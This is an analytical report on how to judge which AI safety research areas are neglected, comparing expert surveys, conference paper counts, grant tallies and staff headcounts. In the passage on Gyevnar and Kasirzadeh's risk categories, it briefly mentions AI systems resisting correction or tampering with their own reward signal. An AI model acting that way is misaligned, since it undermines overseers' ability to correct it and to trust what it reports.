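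Two of the interviewees, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wanted more work on black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, relative to mechanistic interpretability. Cotra thought that such evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed, whereas interpretability might provide everything but had made little progress and could take too long. Their view is more useful to a funder than a vote for the best direction, because it shows which way they would shift effort between two areas. However, it is only two people's opinion from nearly three years ago.

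Three interviewees also thought the field had historically underestimated public outreach and policy. Leaders at the 2026 summit still asked for more of both, even though governance had grown by then. The interviewer warns that the sample was not representative and that nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. The counts are also minimums, because not every subject came up in every conversation.

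A 2026 survey by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, used the word "neglected" without defining it. According to CaML's write-up, *what is the alignment community thinking*, it put 15 statements to a public vote on the Effective Altruism Forum and received 1,444 votes in total. A panel of 14 researchers also rated all but one of the statements. Answers ran from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

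Public voters disagreed most about the statement "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community". CaML concluded from the comments that the two sides often used different standards. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention that non-human suffering gets with what is morally at stake, while those who disagreed tended to compare it with how much most people care. The two groups could therefore disagree even if they accepted the same estimate of how many researchers work on the subject.

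CaML also asked about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Only 3 of 73 public voters agreed that research on them was on track. Yet public voters on average disagreed (−1.2) that additional work on s-risks matters more than additional work on existential risk. They apparently thought s-risk research was behind without thinking that more of it would have the highest return.

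The panel disagreed with the public on the second point and averaged +1.2. A commenter pointed out that about half of the panel's members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, or had a strong interest in them, and CaML accepted the criticism. The panel had only 14 people, so a different selection could easily have reversed the result.

### What the surveys leave out

| Source | Who answered | What they judged | Closest sense of "neglected" |
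|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 technical specialists | Importance, and progress from an extra $10 million | High marginal return |
| Gekker and colleagues | More than 20 security and policy experts | Importance and cost-effectiveness | High marginal return |
| February 2026 survey | 59 summit attendees | Whether to spend more or less | High marginal return |
| Berg and colleagues | About 125 alignment researchers | Promise, and coverage of plausible approaches | Short of the right work |
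| *Big Picture AI Safety* | 17 interviewees | The activity that would most reduce risk | None directly; mainly importance |
| CaML | 14 panellists and a public vote | Neglect, progress and marginal importance | Varied by question and respondent |

Official lists of priorities can't replace these surveys. The 2026 Singapore Consensus aims to set out points of broad agreement, and it went through several rounds of revision in response to comments from conference participants. That process can show that a wide range of people consider an area worth pursuing, but it doesn't rank areas, and it could drop an area that only a few specialists recognise as important.

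None of these exercises asked respondents to estimate how many papers, people or dollars each area already had. The summit attendees needed some idea of current spending to say whether it should rise or fall, but the question included no information about it. O'Brien and colleagues showed respondents a short description of each topic, without the example papers that appear in their published list.

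Specialists may know the size of their own areas well enough without such help, but none of these surveys tested whether they do. The closest test was of opinions, when Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers to predict how their peers would rate each research direction. The predictions were very accurate, although the same researchers wrongly thought that most of their peers expected AGI within five years. Researchers could also know which directions are popular without knowing how much money and staff each has.

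## What do publication counts and research maps show?

A few areas dominate published AI safety research. In two recent counts of conference papers, interpretability makes up 28% and 35%, multi-agent safety 1% to 2%, and AI control almost nothing. The figures for the large areas are fairly reliable, but those for the small areas, which people most often call neglected, depend heavily on how the papers are sorted.

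Even the size of the field is uncertain. Published collections and estimates range from 383 papers to about 56,000, mainly because they use different definitions of AI safety and different sources. Each way of mapping the literature also introduces its own errors.

### Following citations

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, groups scientific papers into "research clusters" based on citations between them. Its online Map of Science places clusters with strong citation links near one another. An analyst still has to decide which clusters are about safety. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (where a system learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one). They found eight with a significant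 amount of relevant research, according to Acharya's summary.

Citations can lead to relevant papers that don't use the expected words. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes how Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched AI articles for terms from a US government framework on AI risk, then picked out the 18 citation clusters in which at least 25% of the articles matched. Combining citations with keywords also helps with generic words. CSET reports that "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" were widely scattered across AI clusters, so a search for those words alone would return a lot of unrelated work.

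However, up to three-quarters of the articles in such a cluster may not match, and many of those may be about something else. A cluster's size is therefore a poor measure of the effort going into a safety problem. Clusters also reflect how academics cite one another, which may have little to do with kinds of risk. The prominent clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covered themes such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). An area with a few dozen papers may never form its own cluster.

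*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* suggests that funders could find neglected areas by comparing computer-made clusters with experts' own maps of the field. This comparison would work only if the clusters and maps divided the field in roughly the same way.

### Searching for keywords

A keyword search takes less work, but the choice of words can greatly change the result. For *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas. They adjusted each query until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant. Interpretability, together with the broader field of explainable AI, was already the largest source of growth.

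Even if 90% of a query's results are relevant, the query may miss a lot of relevant work. Juric and colleagues also left out some areas, such as verifiability, because they couldn't find a query that returned mostly relevant results. An area can therefore be missing from a map simply because its terms are hard to search for.

A 2026 history of the field had the opposite problem with arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The bare word "interpretability" matched far too many papers. Dropping it and keeping narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" (a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into simpler parts), cut the total severalfold. The narrower query found 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. Either query could be right, depending on whether we want to measure all attempts to explain machine learning models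 or one research programme.

Separate searches for each area also count some papers twice. To avoid this, the author ran one combined search that counted each paper once:

| Year | Safety papers found by the combined search |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 |
| 2022 | 427 |
| 2023 | 890 |
| 2024 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 3,813 |

This series shows the field's growth better than the sum of the separate searches does, but it doesn't show how the field divides into areas. The separate search for RLHF and related methods returned 1,777 papers in 2025, equal to 47% of the combined total of 3,813. We can't conclude that RLHF made up 47% of AI safety papers, because the two searches used different terms and many of the 1,777 papers may not be among the 3,813.

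A steep rise in publication counts from almost nothing may also partly reflect wider use of a new term. These searches find very little on agent foundations before 2024, although researchers had worked on it for about a decade, because the term is newer than the work.

### Reading the papers

People can correct many of these mistakes by reading what a search returns. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) did this for mostly peer-reviewed research in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained an AI term, a word starting with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers.

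They then checked titles and abstracts, and then full texts, removing papers that were not mainly about AI, did not show a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven of those the keyword search had found.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing when its input is corrupted or unusual. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction or tampering with its own reward signal.

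The search favoured the other group, so this result may not mean that researchers neglect undesirable behaviour. Papers on noisy data often use the word "robust", but an interpretability paper, or one about systems that resist correction, might use none of the three word stems and be found only through citation tracing. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints.

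*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) extended the collection to 1,780 papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. If it kept all 383 original papers, the additions make up more than three-quarters of the new collection. They fill a real gap, but the mix of topics now depends on the choice of laboratories. For example, adding one that specialises in interpretability would make interpretability look like a larger part of the field.

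### Training a model to sort them

The literature is too large to read this way, so the biggest counts come from computer models. ETO defined safety research as work to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety research or not. They used the labels to build a classifier, then ran it on all the English-language AI articles in ETO's collection.

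ETO's latest figures include 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. The same calculation with ETO's figures for AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety makes up roughly 3% of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* had put the share at about 2% for 2018 to 2023.

The definition is broad enough to include robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but it leaves out most policy research. We therefore cannot use the 56,000 articles to judge whether governance is neglected, and many of them have little to do with the risks that most funders of AI safety worry about.

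ETO's *Documentation* reports that, in testing, 73.1% of the articles the classifier labelled as safety research really were (its precision), and that it found 79.8% of the actual safety articles (its recall). If those rates held for all 56,000 articles, about 15,000 wouldn't belong and the classifier would have missed about 10,000 others. The two errors would largely offset each other in the total, but the 15,000 wrong entries would make the list a poor basis for judging particular topics.

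The true precision may well be lower, because ETO gathered its test articles partly from safety-relevant conferences and workshops. The AI literature as a whole contains far more unrelated articles that the classifier could mislabel. The concept is also hard to define. Other researchers who independently labelled 256 of the articles agreed with the first reader only 75% of the time.

Successive releases aren't safely comparable either. ETO's previous figures imply about 13,500 American safety articles for 2018 to 2023, compared with 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The total should have risen, because ETO reports that American output grew by 66% over the later period. The drop probably reflects a change in the data, since ETO says it has improved its records of where authors work.

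### Asking a language model

Unlike a keyword search, a language model can use context to tell whether "alignment" refers to an AI system's goals or to lining up two images. A 2026 project used one to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as safety research and assigned each to one of 17 areas. The number of safety papers per year rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

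Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The ten included the same three, as well as conferences on AI in general, language processing and AI ethics. One model screened every paper and kept doubtful cases, which left 3,172 safety candidates. Another model, with longer instructions, kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other goal.

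Silva and Oduro also had a model from a different developer repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the first step and 85% at the second. Most candidates pass the second step, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.46 at the second step, so the total of 2,182 is fairly uncertain. For the broad groups of research areas, kappa was 0.83.

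One author then judged all 131 disagreements and sided with the study's labels in 96 of them. On the first screening, however, the author sided with the study in only 12 of 30 cases, and every error was a paper the model should have dropped. Nobody checked papers on which both models might have made the same mistake.

### Why two maps of similar papers differ

| Area | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
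|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 91 (4.2%) |
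| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such category | 13 (0.6%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave for study) | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
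| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (less than 0.1%) |
| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (less than 0.1%) |
| **Total** | **2,328** | **2,182** |

Silva and Oduro report that interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers, compared with 60% in the three-conference count. Much of the difference comes from how papers are divided between red-teaming and adversarial robustness. Both areas involve attacks on models, and together they account for 25% of the papers in each count.

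The choice of categories matters even more for evaluations. Dangerous-capability evaluations alone make up 2.4% of papers in one count and 0.5% in the other. Adding Silva and Oduro's two other evaluation categories raises the share in their count to 5.3%. Even that may be too low, because they left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers publish many new tests.

The gap between 28% and 35% for interpretability is harder to explain. The difference in years covered probably accounts for some of it. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, and 43% of the papers in the three-conference count are from 2026. But for this to explain the whole gap, interpretability would have had to drop from about a third of safety papers to a fifth in a single year. If it made up 35% of the 1,320 safety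 papers in the three-conference count from 2020 to 2025, that would be about 460 papers, leaving fewer than 200 among the 999 from 2026.

The choice of conferences may explain some of the rest. The language-processing conferences and the general AI conference might matter, but the ethics conferences can't matter much, since they published only 63 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers. The two projects also gave their models different instructions. Silva and Oduro counted interpretability research as safety research if it gave general insight into how models represent information or reason, even when it studied toy models.

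The definition of safety can change the results far more than any of this. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) filtered papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. They kept 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords. Silva and Oduro had 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own data, but had labelled only 27% of them as safety research. They had labelled 31% as reliability, which includes explanations of narrow models, and 32% as general machine learning. The two projects agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

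The keyword searches give a rough third estimate of interpretability's share. The narrow query found 657 papers from 2025, equal to 17% of that year's combined total, although some of them may not be included in that total. Interpretability's share of effort could therefore be from about a sixth to a third, which is large on any of these measures.

The maps agree more closely on growth. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024 at the three conferences, and from 1.5% to 4.0% in Silva and Oduro's data. Results from the combined keyword search more than doubled in the same year. The projects used different definitions and partly different sources, so this agreement is good evidence that the growth was real.

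A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that less work is being done. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". But the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, so those shares correspond to about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

### Why small areas are hard to count

Even a classifier with a low error rate can greatly overcount a small area. Suppose a literature has 10,000 papers and 200 of them, or 2%, belong to one area. A classifier finds all 200 but also misfiles 1% of the other 9,800 papers into the area. That adds 98 papers, for a reported count of 298. About a third of those papers don't belong, and the area looks about 50% larger than it is.

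If an area has 3,000 of the 10,000 papers, misfiling 1% of the other 7,000 into it adds only 70 papers, about 2% of the reported count.

In general, let *p* be the area's true share, *r* the fraction of its papers that the classifier finds, and *f* the fraction of other papers that it misfiles into the area. Then

share of the count that is wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

If the classifier in the example also missed a fifth of the area's real papers, *r* would be 0.8 and 38% of the count would be wrong.

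The three-conference count has 45 multi-agent papers. If the model had misfiled 1% of the other safety papers as multi-agent, about 23 of those 45 would be wrong. The same error rate would account for only about 17 of the 657 interpretability papers. The model could also miss multi-agent papers, for instance by filing a paper on collusion between AI systems under scheming. So both figures for multi-agent safety, 1.9% and 0.9%, are small, but the difference between them isn't strong evidence of anything.

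Data from 2019 suggests that the total count of safety papers is not greatly inflated. The model labelled only 9 of that year's 2,701 papers as safety research, so it wrongly included at most 0.33% of them. If the same limit held in other years, at most about 180 of the 2,328 papers labelled as safety research (8%) would be wrong. The error rate may be higher for recent papers, since many more of them study language models and mention safety in passing.

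Small areas are the easiest to check by hand. The three-conference project published its labels and the model's explanation for each one, so a reader could check all 45 multi-agent safety abstracts in an afternoon. Finding papers that the model wrongly filed elsewhere would take longer, but a keyword search of the other abstracts would turn up many of them.

### What every map misses

ETO cannot tell how much research companies leave unpublished, and some non-profits also withhold work. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its research, for security reasons. That decision would have made agent foundations look smaller than it was.

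Conference counts also leave out workshop papers, technical reports, blog posts and preprints that never reach a main conference. These make up a large part of safety research, so a low count is weak evidence that an area is small. Control has only nine papers in one count and two in the other, but the specialist organisations that work on it don't depend on conference papers as a university researcher might. Silva and Oduro find it striking that control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for only 28 of their 2,182 papers. A lot of work in those areas probably appears as company or government reports, and some probably stays private.

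Maps are better at showing gaps within published work. Silva and Oduro examined whether safety researchers address racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the title or abstract, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Their instructions put most work on social bias in the ethics category, so they also checked the wording of the 254 race-focused papers across all categories. Only three described the harm in safety terms. These counts show that work on racial harm rarely appears as safety research. Whether safety researchers should do this work is a value judgement, and some would say that ethics researchers already cover it.

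The counts by area don't measure how good or useful a paper is. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, while about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on systems in real use. Relying on automated measurements could be a serious weakness in research on how people are harmed, but it may not matter for a paper on the internal workings of a model. Citations aren't a good substitute for judging quality either. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 were cited 28 times on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Other researchers evidently use this work, but it may not have made any AI system safer.

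Relevance to existential risk is just as difficult to judge. The three-conference count leaves it out because language models judged it poorly and people sometimes contradicted one another. The count does record which papers had a link to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had one, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked did. Much of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Their work may be just as relevant, or some of them may be describing ordinary machine learning research as safety because the topic has become popular. A funder could find out by reading a random sample of papers from each area and recording how many deal with the problem the funder cares about.

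## What do tallies of money and people by area show?

Interpretability accounts for 28% to 35% of the safety papers in the two conference counts, but only about $1 million of the $764 million in the most detailed public list of grants. This gap is weak evidence that interpretability is badly underfunded, because the list leaves out most of the money that pays for it, including company salaries, venture investment and general grants to organisations that work in several areas. In headcounts, which include some company staff, interpretability is one of the largest areas.

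### What a tally can and can't add up

To build a funding tally, an analyst collects grant records from funders' databases and announcements, converts the amounts to one currency and assigns each grant to a research area. These assignments are often rough. For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an analyst spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's grants and classified most of them from their names alone.

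Adding up the grants is also difficult, because funders and recipients publish several kinds of figure. The 2026 history of the field, which also supplied the keyword counts of papers, contains examples of each:

| Kind of figure | Example | Problem with adding it to itemised grants |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's annual totals | Open Philanthropy, $304.5 million | They include many of the same grants |
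| Government programme budget | Canada's institute, C$50 million over five years | Much of it may be unspent |
| Venture investment | Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, $50 million | Investors expect a return, and the money also pays for products |
| Pledge | FTX Future Fund, about $160 million | The fund paid only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before it collapsed in 2022 |

Pooled funds create another risk of double counting. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the £27 million in the Alignment Project includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from the Canadian and Australian institutes, the British agency ARIA and Schmidt Sciences. The 2026 history counts the project under the UK institute and has separate entries for all of these contributors except OpenAI, so adding the entries may count some contributions twice. The project's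 60 grants range from learning theory to economics, so a single entry for the fund can't show which areas received the money.

### The $763.6 million tally

The history's main tally has 79 entries worth $763.6 million. About $415 million came from philanthropy, $339 million from governments and $9 million from the AI Safety Fund. The history assigns $680.0 million to research areas and leaves the other $83.6 million unassigned.

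Field-building, which includes fellowships, training and funds that pass money on to others, received $326.1 million, or 48% of the assigned money. Evaluations received $96.7 million and interpretability $1.04 million.

The order of the two largest areas depends on where the author put government institutes. The entire Canadian and Australian programmes and the EU AI Office's money count as evaluations and make up $66 million of that area's $96.7 million. But the £100 million Britain gave its institute counts as field-building, even though the institute is well known for evaluations. Moving that money to evaluations, about $125 million at the history's exchange rate, would leave field-building with $201 million and raise evaluations to $222 million.

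Some of the entries combine multiple grants. The history records $144 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Manifund reports that SFF recommended 88 grants in 2025 alone, more than the history's 79 entries for all funders and years, so the SFF entries must be totals for whole years or funding rounds. Even if all of the $83.6 million without an area came from SFF, the history would still assign at least $60 million of SFF's money to areas in bulk. Any interpretability grants within those bulk amounts are missing from the $1.04 million.

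The tally also misses much of what the largest funder has given. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Together, these commitments are almost three times the total of the funder's itemised grants in the history across all years, most of which are listed under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

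The gaps are just as large within a single area. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that 68% of the $28 million in technical grants it identified for 2024, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The history lists only one Open Philanthropy grant under evaluations, for $1.5 million. The $28 million is only a sixth of what the funder now reports for 2024, although the funder's figure covers a wider range of work and the analysis was done before the year ended.

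### Do interpretability papers run ahead of the money?

The history's most striking result is that interpretability has 36.9 times as many papers as its grants would predict. Its author measures the gap between attention and money in each area as

gap = log₂[papers ÷ (field average × grants)],

where the field average is the number of papers per dollar across the areas. An area with exactly as many papers as its grants predict has a gap of 0, and each doubling of its papers adds 1. Interpretability's gap is about 5.2, because 2 to the power of 5.2 is roughly 36.9.

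Funders other than those behind the $1.04 million must have paid for most of the interpretability research. The history's keyword search found 1,223 interpretability papers from 2020 to 2025. If $1.04 million had paid for all of them, each would have cost about $850, which wouldn't cover a week of a researcher's time.

Missing money would remove the gap if it raised interpretability's funding to $1.04 million × 36.9, or $38.4 million. The factor would then fall to 1, assuming the field average stays fixed. Goodfire's $50 million round would be more than enough. The history doesn't include another $150 million that the company announced in February 2026 in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

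| Money counted as interpretability funding | Total | Papers relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants only | $1.04 million | 36.9 |
| Grants and Goodfire's $50 million round | $51.04 million | 0.75 |
| Grants and both Goodfire rounds | $201.04 million | 0.19 |

With the first round included, interpretability has slightly fewer papers than its money predicts, so the gap changes direction.

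This test is a little unfair because it adds venture money to interpretability but not to other areas. The history lists another $218.5 million invested in four AI security companies. If we include all the venture money and assume that the field average comes from the $680.0 million assigned to areas, the average falls and interpretability's factor rises to about 1.05 with the first Goodfire round, or 0.31 with both. A factor of 1.05 would mean that interpretability has almost exactly as many papers as expected.

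Not all of Goodfire's money pays for safety research. The company also sells a platform for designing and monitoring models, and it uses interpretability to look for scientific discoveries, such as new signs of Alzheimer's disease. Some of the money will also pay for work published after the papers counted here. If the field average stays fixed, closing the gap would require counting about 75% of the first round as interpretability funding, or about 19% of the two rounds together. The 19% is easily plausible for a company whose main subject is interpretability, but much of the $150 million can't have paid for papers written by 2025.

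We don't need to settle how much of Goodfire's money to include, because one modest grant can change the factor so much that it shouldn't guide funding. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* describes a $2.18 million grant to an organisation that works on evaluations, interpretability and governance. If a third of that paid for interpretability and the tally assigned none of it there, correcting the tally would cut the factor by 40%, from 36.9 to about 22.

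The low grant total may still matter to people who can't use company money. A university group might be unable to get a grant even while start-ups and AI companies hire large interpretability teams. A funder could check this by counting the good academic proposals that go unfunded, which the 36.9 factor doesn't measure.

### The money that no area tally captures

AI companies don't publish what they spend on each area of safety research, so analysts estimate it from staff numbers. A 2023 overview of safety funding multiplied the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and other costs. It put the combined spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The overview describes this estimate as probably conservative because such companies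 spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

The answer depends heavily on which staff count as safety researchers. The 2025 headcount lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. At the 2023 overview's costs per employee, these 85 people would cost about $45 million a year. But Arb Research's 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs through further training. Most of them work in teams that prepare commercial models for release. At $400,000 to $600,000 each, 500 people would cost $200 million to $300 million a year.

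Some of this work mainly makes products more useful, so counting all of it would exaggerate the effort going into safety, but leaving it all out would also be misleading. The history found no itemised grants for RLHF or red-teaming, although alignment training and red-teaming are among the largest areas by number of papers. Philanthropists have little reason to pay for methods that companies already need, so the lack of grants is weak evidence that these areas are neglected.

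Company salaries alone could close the interpretability gap. The 2025 headcount lists all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability. At the 2023 overview's figure of $600,000 per employee, they would cost $24 million a year and raise the area's total above $38.4 million in under two years. If only half of them worked on interpretability, reaching that total would take a little over three years.

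The cost of university research is even less certain. The 2023 overview's estimates of the academic contribution ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, excluding work paid for by funders in the effective altruism movement. The low figure included only academics connected with the movement. The author chose a cautious best guess of about $1 million, plus $10 million for a US government programme.

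General-support grants cause a different problem, because analysts can see how much was given but not how it was used. FAR.AI, which received the more than $30 million announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, has worked on robustness, interpretability and red-teaming. An analyst could assign all the money to its best-known area, split it equally between areas or leave it unassigned, and each choice would change which areas appear neglected by funders. It would be better to ask the organisation how its staff divide their time, though it may not have kept records.

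An organisation's work also changes. The history treats AI control as Redwood Research's area and records $32 million in grants to Redwood from 2021 to 2023, but Redwood had a formal control agenda only by 2023. Much of the money that the tally counts under AI control therefore came before that area had taken shape.

### Other tallies and newer figures

More detailed tallies often sort money by cause rather than by area of safety research. One analyst went through the websites of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025 and assigned each organisation one or two causes. The analyst's low estimate for each cause included only organisations that clearly specialised in it, while the high estimate also included every organisation with some relevant work. AI accounted for between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of the $34.2 million total. The average, $29.4 million, is 86%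 of the total.

This method shows the uncertainty created by organisations that do several things, and it could also be applied to research areas. For example, the low estimate for interpretability would include only money given to specialist groups, while the high estimate would add all the money given to mixed organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI. If the range were wide, the data couldn't support a claim about neglect.

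SFF's 2026 categories don't show much about funding by research area either. Manifund reports $63.1 million in recommendations from the main round: $31.2 million from the Freedom track, $13.5 million from the Main track, $8.0 million from the Fairness track and $10.4 million from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". These labels describe how SFF organised its decisions, so a funder would have to read all 115 grants to find out how much went to, say, evaluations.

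The most important change since the history's tally is the size of individual grants. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, more than the history records from all funders over two decades. In August alone it committed $352 million. Its $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, equals nearly a quarter of all the money the history assigned to areas. The funder has also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Any ranking of areas made before these grants may be out of date.

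Public databases haven't kept up with recent grants. Manifund found 75 grants worth $240.6 million listed for 2026 in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund. The list lacked the Resolution grant, the Redwood grant and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Those three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 listed.

Other funders publish less about their grants. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million in total, but Manifund can trace only 9% of that to individual grants. Leaving untraceable money out of a tally will tend to undercount whichever areas these funders prefer, and guessing where it went would add invented data.

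### How many people work in each area?

The total of about 1,100 FTE comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Its author used Google and an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety. The list has 70 technical organisations, a few of them now closed, and 45 that work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects.

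The author gave each technical organisation one category. Adding up the FTE at organisations that were still active gives 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in the safety of language models, 11 in AI control, 11 in multi-agent safety and 8 in agent foundations. Another 210 are in a miscellaneous group that includes Google DeepMind and FAR.AI.

Putting each organisation in one category produces some large errors. Anthropic accounts for a third of the interpretability total, although its researchers also work on alignment training and control. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers are in the miscellaneous group. These two errors partly cancel out. Even without Anthropic, interpretability would have 82 people, many more than control or multi-agent safety.

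Some individual entries are also doubtful. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. Google DeepMind's safety team is listed with 30 people, but a commenter thought it had more than 40. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but a staff member there estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI.

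The analysis probably misses more people in universities than anywhere else. An academic safety researcher pointed out, and the author agreed, that it counts people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many who do similar work under another name. Areas that overlap with ordinary machine learning, such as robustness and interpretability, are likely to be undercounted more than agent foundations, which has few researchers outside dedicated groups.

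Arb Research counted by research agenda instead, so one organisation could appear in several places. Its reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and say they are not specialists in most of the subjects. They asked 10 friends in the field to review a draft, then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew. The project's *Methodology* page describes in detail how the team collected and sorted papers, but gives no procedure for estimating staff numbers.

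The resulting ranges are wide. Arb gives 100 to 200 FTE for reverse engineering, which tries to work out the calculations inside a network, and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which includes work on sparse autoencoders. Its estimates for the 14 agendas on models' internal workings total 384 to 934 FTE. This sum is too high because some people appear under more than one agenda. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, is named under at least four. But if the estimate for reverse engineering is right, interpretability has at least 100 people, however much the other agendas overlap.

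For smaller areas, the two headcounts are closer in absolute terms. Arb estimates 20 to 25 FTE for two agendas on aligning several AI systems, compared with 11 in the organisation list. Including four more agendas from Arb's "multi-agent first" section would raise its total to between 40 and 65, but these are mostly about human values and institutions rather than interactions between AI systems. For control, Arb estimates 5 to 50 FTE, so the true number could be well below the organisation list's 11 or more than four times as high.

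### Which areas are large or small?

| Area | Itemised grants in the 2026 history | FTE in the organisation list | FTE in Arb's review | Share of safety papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 122 | 384–934, with overlaps | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | None for RLHF | No separate category | More than 500 | 19.6% |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | 100 | More than 261, with overlaps | 2.4%, dangerous capabilities only |
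| AI control | At least $32 million | 11 | 5–50 | 0.4% |
| Governance | At least $55 million | Part of 489 non-technical | Not covered | 1.1% |

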